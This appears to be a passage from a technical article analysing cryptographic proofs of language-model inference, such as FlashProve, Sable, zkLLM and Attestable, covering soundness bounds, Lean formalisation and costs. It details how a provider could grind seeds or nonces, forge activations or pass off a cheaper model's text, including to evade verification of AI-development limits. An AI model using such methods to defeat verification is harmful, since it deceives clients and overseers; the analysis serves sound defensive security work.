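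None of the substitutions and forgeries tested reproduced the genuine model's activations. The test applied the genuine model's weights to both the genuine activations and the substituted or forged ones, then averaged the differences between the results.

| Test | Paths or inputs | Smallest difference |
|---|---|---|
| Two image classifiers with different training data | 176,100 paths | 0.070 |
| Llama-2-7B's base version in place of its chat version | 25 texts | about 0.013 |
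| Forged Llama-2-7B activations, optimised to fit a false trace | about 3.5 million paths | 0.373 |

The client can't compute these differences because it doesn't have the genuine activations. It checks only whether the committed values are consistent with one another, so the results are indirect evidence that a random path would expose these cheats.

These results provide little evidence about grinding. Even if all 3.5 million paths were independent, finding no successful forgery would show only that a forgery passes less than about once in a million attempts, which is roughly 20 bits of security. The paths aren't independent, because thousands of them test the same forged trace. Committing to a whole trace takes 5.8 milliseconds, so a provider that computed its own challenges could make a million attempts in about an hour and a half.

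A more careful forger can also change fewer neurons. Anchuri and colleagues show that if a forger alters one neuron in a layer of N, a random path finds it with probability 1/N. In a layer of 4,096 neurons, the client would need about 2,800 independent paths for an even chance of detection, and about 114,000 to reduce the chance of missing the change to 2⁻⁴⁰. Anchuri and colleagues leave security against arbitrary forgeries of language-model outputs open. Their design suits a live client that wants to catch a cheaper substitute model, but replacing the client's challenge with a hash would remove most of the protection.

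### The seed that picks the tokens

A provider can also grind the seed for the random numbers that select a reply's tokens. Language models usually draw each token from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can produce different replies. A provider that controls the seed can generate several replies and prove only the one it prefers. Every proof is valid, because the committed model does produce that reply with that seed. The soundness bound doesn't apply, since the provider never proves a false statement.

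If the provider already knows which reply it wants, it doesn't have to run the model for every seed. The probabilities of the tokens in a fixed reply depend on the prompt and the earlier tokens, not on the seed, so the provider can compute them once and then test seeds by hashing alone. If the reply has 40 tokens and the model gives each of them probability 1/2, about one seed in 2⁴⁰ produces the whole reply. With a fast hash, the search would cost well under a dollar at the prices estimated earlier. No seed can produce a token that the decoding rule excludes, and the search quickly becomes too expensive for less likely replies.

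Sable prevents this by deriving the seed from the client's nonce, which is part of the statement. Once the client has sent the prompt and the nonce, only one output is correct. The provider can refuse to answer, but it can't prove a different reply to the same request.

The client can now grind instead, by sending the same prompt with thousands of nonces and publishing only the most embarrassing reply, with a valid proof. The proof shows that the model can give such a reply, but not how often it does.

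FlashProve-Next has a client nonce too, mainly to prevent the provider from reusing old replies. Its random numbers also depend on a secret key and on a second nonce that the server chooses. The key keeps the random numbers secret, because a client who knew them could learn something about the model's internal scores from every reply. The server's nonce stops a client from reusing random numbers to probe the model.

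But the server chooses its nonce after it receives the request. It can privately try several nonces, then send the client the one that leads to the reply it wants, as if it were the first. Song explicitly leaves this attack out of scope because it doesn't save the provider any computing time. That fits a system built to detect cost-cutting, but it makes the proof weak evidence in a dispute about what the model would normally have said.

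A provider could close this gap by committing to its nonce before it sees the client's nonce and the prompt. Hashing the two nonces together would then give a seed that neither side controls. Either side could still abandon a request and start again, so someone would have to record the requests that never led to a published reply.

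## Assumptions and security claims of current systems

A client can recompute Sable's error bound for any grinding budget because Solberg published the field sizes, the number of openings, the puzzles and the error of every kind of challenge. Other inference provers are harder to assess. In the table below, a dash means that published comparisons and news reports don't settle the point, although the original paper or code may.

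| System | Weight commitment | Binding rests on | Hides weights, zero-knowledge | Arithmetic field | Challenge hash, error, Q and puzzles | Security analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve (2026) | Merkle trees over Reed–Solomon codewords | collision resistance of BLAKE2b | yes | about 2⁶⁴ elements | – | Lean proofs; technical report without peer review |
| Sable (2026) | Merkle trees over Reed–Solomon codewords | collision resistance of BLAKE3 | no | about 2³¹; challenges from 2¹²⁴ and 2²⁴⁸ | BLAKE3; 2⁻¹⁰³·⁴ per query for any Q; 30-bit and 11-bit puzzles | paper; main theorem proved in outline |
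| NanoZK (2026) | root hash, with polynomial commitments in each layer's proof | collision resistance and discrete logarithm | yes | – | – | paper; hiding of the links between layers only asymptotic |
| zkGPT (2025) | Hyrax | discrete logarithm | yes | about 2²⁵⁴ | – | peer-reviewed paper |
| zkLLM (2024) | Hyrax or a pairing-based scheme | discrete logarithm or a Diffie–Hellman assumption | yes | about 2²⁵⁴ | – | peer-reviewed paper |

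Solberg calls zkLLM's commitment pairing-based, while Song identifies it as Hyrax. A pairing-based scheme such as KZG would need a secret setup, which Hyrax does not. Song is probably right, since zkDL, an earlier system with the same first author, uses Hyrax.

The table omits DeepProve and ZKTorch because a description of their methods isn't enough to determine a security level. DeepProve, by Gailly and colleagues, combines sumcheck with lookup arguments, and ZKTorch merges many small pairing-based proofs into one. A typical sumcheck round, for example, has an error of about 2⁻²⁹ with a challenge from a 31-bit field and about 2⁻²⁵² with one from a 254-bit field. A client would need to know the field, the commitment and the hash function before comparing either system with Sable.

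### What a missing error bound means

Omitting the error bound, or the number Q of hashes a provider can compute, matters less when the field is large. *zkGPT*, by Qu, Sun and colleagues, combines GKR with lookups and proves an inference of GPT-2, a small language model, in about 22 seconds. If a lookup test in a field of 2²⁵⁴ elements covers 2⁴⁰ values, its error is roughly 2⁻²¹⁴ per query, so even a provider that computes 2⁸⁰ hashes gets a lucky challenge with probability at most about 2⁻¹³⁴.

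The commitment is then the weaker part. According to Solberg, zkLLM and zkGPT work over the fields of the elliptic curves BLS12-381 and BN254. Both curves have pairings, which let an attacker move a discrete logarithm from the curve into a finite field, where faster methods exist. For BN254, estimates of the work this attack takes are closer to 2¹⁰⁰ than to 2¹²⁸.

This also weakens the formal guarantee, because an extractor that reruns a forger once for each of its Q hash queries needs at least Q² steps. If discrete logarithms take 2¹⁰⁰ steps, the security argument rules out a forger only while Q is below 2⁵⁰. One graphics card can compute that many hashes in 31 hours, for about $80. No known attack uses this gap, but 100 bits of security for the curve doesn't mean that the proof guarantees 100 bits against grinding.

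When a system does its ordinary arithmetic in a small field, a client can't rule out a practical attack without also knowing the size of the field that challenges come from. Sable does its ordinary arithmetic in a 31-bit field but draws the challenge for its lookup test from a field of 2¹²⁴ elements, which gives the test 92.9 bits of security before its puzzle. If the challenge came from a field of 2⁶² elements instead, the test would have about 31 bits, and a graphics card could find a lucky challenge in a fraction of a second.

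An asymptotic theorem leaves a similar gap. It typically states that the error is "negligible", meaning that it eventually falls faster than the inverse of any polynomial in a security parameter λ. Errors of 2^(−λ) and 2^(60−λ) are both negligible, but for λ = 100 the first is 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and the second is 2⁻⁴⁰, which anyone with a graphics card can overcome by grinding in two minutes.

The function being proved can also be underspecified. Solberg objects that zkLLM and zkGPT approximate non-linear steps without fixing the exact integer arithmetic of the served model. If he is right, a client has to reconstruct the function from the constraints to know what a valid proof establishes, even if the soundness error is very small.

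### How FlashProve works

Anthropic released FlashProve on 2 November 2026. Its Frontier Red Team, which studies risks from advanced models, built the prototype with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare, according to Help Net Security. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Develops Tools to Confirm AI Models’ Identities* (2026) reports that Anthropic hopes such proofs could help verify compliance with limits on the pace of AI development. A provider trying to evade such limits might spend far more on a forgery than one trying to save computing time, so the security parameters matter a great deal for this use.

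The test model was Llama 4 Maverick, an open mixture-of-experts model from Meta that has 400.7 billion weights and uses about 16 billion of them for each token. FlashProve starts from a version whose weights a third party had quantized to 4 bits. It replaces the network with an integer function and uses lookup tables for the non-linear steps.

The protocol is based on interactive oracle proofs, in which the prover supplies long strings and the verifier reads only a few randomly chosen positions. In practice, the prover sends a Merkle root in place of each string and then opens the chosen positions. According to Solberg, FlashProve encodes the data with Reed–Solomon codes, builds the Merkle trees with BLAKE2b, and uses proximity tests that hide the data they check.

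All arithmetic takes place in the Goldilocks field, where

p = 2⁶⁴ − 2³² + 1.

This prime suits 64-bit processors but is too small to draw challenges from. A single challenge from the field would give at most 64 bits of security per query, and 2⁶⁴ hashes cost roughly $1.3 million at the prices used earlier for Sable. The designers therefore have to draw challenges from an extension, as Solberg does for his 31-bit prime. A degree-2 extension has about 2¹²⁸ elements and a degree-3 extension about 2¹⁹². If a lookup test covered 2³¹ values, the degree-2 extension would leave 97 bits of security and the degree-3 extension 161.

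### What a proof costs

The prover needs one 80 GB graphics card and about 290 GB of ordinary memory, because it loads the weights one layer-sized segment at a time. Help Net Security reports these measurements for one H100 card and requests of 1,024 tokens:

| Step | Cost |
|---|---|
| Committing to the weights | 39 minutes, repeated when the limit on batches is reached |
| Proving | about 110 tokens per second |
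| Client's download | 6.5 MB for the commitment and 18.78 MB per request |
| Verification | 17 seconds with 24 processor threads, 21 seconds with one |
| Graphics-card time compared with ordinary serving | about 72 times across runs, 94 times at the heaviest load |

The proving speed of 110 tokens per second is for batches. A batch of 24 requests of 1,024 tokens each takes about 223 seconds, so a client waits that long for a proof even though its own share of the work is only about nine seconds.

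Verifying one answer takes little time or bandwidth, but a company that checked 1,000 requests a day would download almost 19 GB and need nearly six hours on a single thread. Using 24 threads on one proof cuts the time by only a fifth, so the company would do better to check several proofs in parallel.

The comparison with ordinary serving uses vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, on the same prompts. Processing a prompt takes less GPU time per token than generating a reply, because the model handles prompt tokens in parallel but generates reply tokens one at a time. The overhead would therefore be smaller relative to a long reply.

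VerInf, an older system, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens of the same model, according to Infobae's account of Anthropic's report. At its batch speed, FlashProve proves 1,000 tokens in about nine seconds, which is more than 5,000 times faster. Differences in hardware and batch size may explain some of the gap.

### Which tokens a proof covers

FlashProve's main benchmark checked only one generated token per request, so its speed is easy to misread. Under the default rule, the proof takes the text in the window as given and shows that the next token is the one the integer model ranks highest. A provider could therefore write 200 tokens with a cheaper model, let the committed model add the last one, and attach a valid proof of that last token. A client might wrongly assume that the proof covers the whole reply.

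An optional rule checks every token of a reply. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that the researchers measured no difference in speed. That is plausible, because a transformer already computes next-token scores at every position in the window it processes, so the prover only has to compare more of those scores with the tokens in the reply.

However, the optional rule has to be looser than "highest-ranked token", because ordinary replies almost never satisfy that rule. The researchers scored 192 replies generated by a conventional floating-point server, and none matched the integer model's first choice at every position. Even at 6.8%, the lower of the two measured disagreement rates, a 100-token reply would match at every position less than one time in a thousand if disagreements were independent.

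The looser rule accepts some tokens that the integer model doesn't rank first, so the strength of the evidence from a passing proof depends on the configured limits. If the limits are wide, text from a similar but cheaper model might also pass, and Ticong notes that acceptance doesn't establish how the text was generated. A client needs to know how often other models' replies pass under the same limits, which the cryptographic soundness error doesn't measure.

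Solberg points out two further gaps. FlashProve doesn't check random sampling, so a provider that draws tokens at random can't prove that it drew them fairly. It also doesn't prove that the model ended the reply, so a reply that the provider cut short still verifies. Sable covers both gaps and handles 16,384 tokens, compared with 1,024 for FlashProve, but it reveals information about the weights and its proofs are 6 to 27 times larger.

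FlashProve is a research prototype. Ticong reports that Anthropic describes the published code as unmaintained and has announced no plans to use it in its commercial Claude services. Anyone who builds on the code therefore has to find and fix later security errors themselves.

### What the Lean proofs cover

FlashProve has an unusually strong security argument. The team stated the protocol in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a mathematical proof, and proved completeness, soundness and zero knowledge. It also wrote a verifier in Lean and proved that it accepts only statements that the soundness theorem covers. This means the verifier performs the checks the theorem assumes, so the theorem's error bound applies to it. A forger may still get a false statement accepted by chance.

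The Lean verifier is slow, so clients would normally use a faster one written in C++. Nobody has proved the C++ verifier correct, although both verifiers gave the same result on every test proof. A client checking an important proof could run both.

An error in the C++ verifier could make it accept a false proof. A correct verifier would reject a false proof from a faulty prover, but an error in the prover could still leak weights or prevent an honest provider from making a proof. A client can protect itself from errors in the C++ verifier by using the Lean verifier instead, but a provider that wants to keep its weights secret has to trust prover code that nobody has formally verified.

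The paper, the Lean protocol and the running code each describe FlashProve, and Anthropic doesn't guarantee that they agree. Lean checks that a theorem follows from its definitions, but someone still has to read those definitions and decide whether they describe the intended system. If the definition of a valid inference omitted a layer, for instance, Lean would accept a correct proof about the wrong network. Anthropic provides an interactive visualizer to help people read the definitions. Claude helped to optimise the system, and Infobae reports that this is why Anthropic included statements that people can audit.

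According to Song, the Lean proofs cover soundness and zero knowledge for single requests, but zero knowledge for batches is not yet formalised. The published speed comes from batches of 24, so the proofs do not cover secrecy for a provider that uses batches to reach that speed.

### Whether the theorem includes the hash

News reports about FlashProve don't give the soundness theorem's error or say whether it allows for Q hash queries. The theorem could take two forms:

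- A live verifier draws the challenges, and the theorem bounds the chance that a false claim survives one conversation. The Fiat–Shamir step then needs a separate argument outside Lean.
- A random oracle supplies the challenges, and the theorem bounds the success of a prover who makes at most Q queries. The Fiat–Shamir step is then part of the formal statement.

The Lean verifier suggests the second form, because it reads finished proof files and so has to compute the challenges itself. A theorem about the whole program would have to include that computation. But the team could also have proved only that the program performs the right algebraic checks for any given challenges. It is unclear from the reports which they proved.

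Whether the theorem covers Fiat–Shamir matters because of transcript errors like those in Jolt and Binius64. Suppose the specification omitted the output from the hash. A theorem that covers Fiat–Shamir would then be false, so it could not be proved in Lean. A theorem that covers only the interactive protocol would still be true, and testing could also miss the error, because the prover and both verifiers could all omit the output in the same way and agree on every test.

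If only the C++ verifier omitted the output from the transcript, it would compute different challenges from the Lean verifier and reject honest proofs, so agreement between the two rules out that error. A missing comparison is harder to find, because honest proofs pass with or without it. To detect one, the tests need false proofs designed to fail only that comparison.

Even a theorem about Q queries would apply to a random oracle, not to the hash function that the program runs. It would therefore not cover attacks that use the hash function's own code, such as the 2025 attack on GKR-based arguments.

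A formal proof may also depend on unproven assumptions without containing any gaps that Lean would report. In FlashProve-Next, the theorem about the executable verifier takes a list of cryptographic assumptions as an input, and Song acknowledges that one entry can absorb probability that the proof leaves unbounded. Anyone who audits FlashProve's theorem should therefore check

1. whether the bound contains Q, and whether the oracle's input includes the weight commitment, the prompt and the output
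2. whether the theorem proves or assumes the proximity gap of the Reed–Solomon code
3. whether it shows that the prover holds suitable weights, or only that such weights exist
4. which field, number of openings and puzzles give the final error, and whether the running code uses the same values.

The last check needs only arithmetic, but it can change the result a lot, because a correct general theorem gives little protection if someone runs the program with 20 openings.

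### A claim nobody can check

Outsiders can carry out these checks for FlashProve, because Anthropic published the code and the proofs, but not for Attestable, which claims 100 bits of security. According to noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, Attestable had not named its proof system by 12 August 2026 and had published nothing that would let others repeat its benchmarks.

Attestable reports 53 tokens per second on one H100 for the open model Gemma 4 31B and a sequence of 16,000 tokens. This speed is believable, since Sable's public code proves about 41 tokens per second for a 32-billion-weight model and a sequence of similar length, on a different card. But speed is little evidence of security, because a prover can open too few positions or omit a value from the transcript without slowing down.

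"100 bits" could have several meanings, with very different consequences for a client who expects a forger to make 2⁶⁴ hash queries:

| Possible meaning | Guarantee for Q = 2⁶⁴ |
|---|---|
| Proven error of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ after 2⁶⁴ queries | error at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰ |
| Proven error of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ per query | error at most 2⁻³⁶ |
| 100 openings of a rate-1/2 code, counted as one bit each | none, since only 48 bits are proven |
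| Work needed to break the weight commitment | none for the challenges |

In the third case, the published proof no longer rules out a forgery after 2⁴⁸ hashes, which one graphics card computes in about eight hours for $20. The best attack may cost much more than that.

Infobae reported on 4 November, in an article about Anthropic's paper, that Attestable had still not published its code. The code would let outsiders find the parameters and look for transcript errors, but showing that those parameters give 100 bits would also require a soundness analysis. Until Attestable publishes both, a client has no value of ε to multiply by Q.
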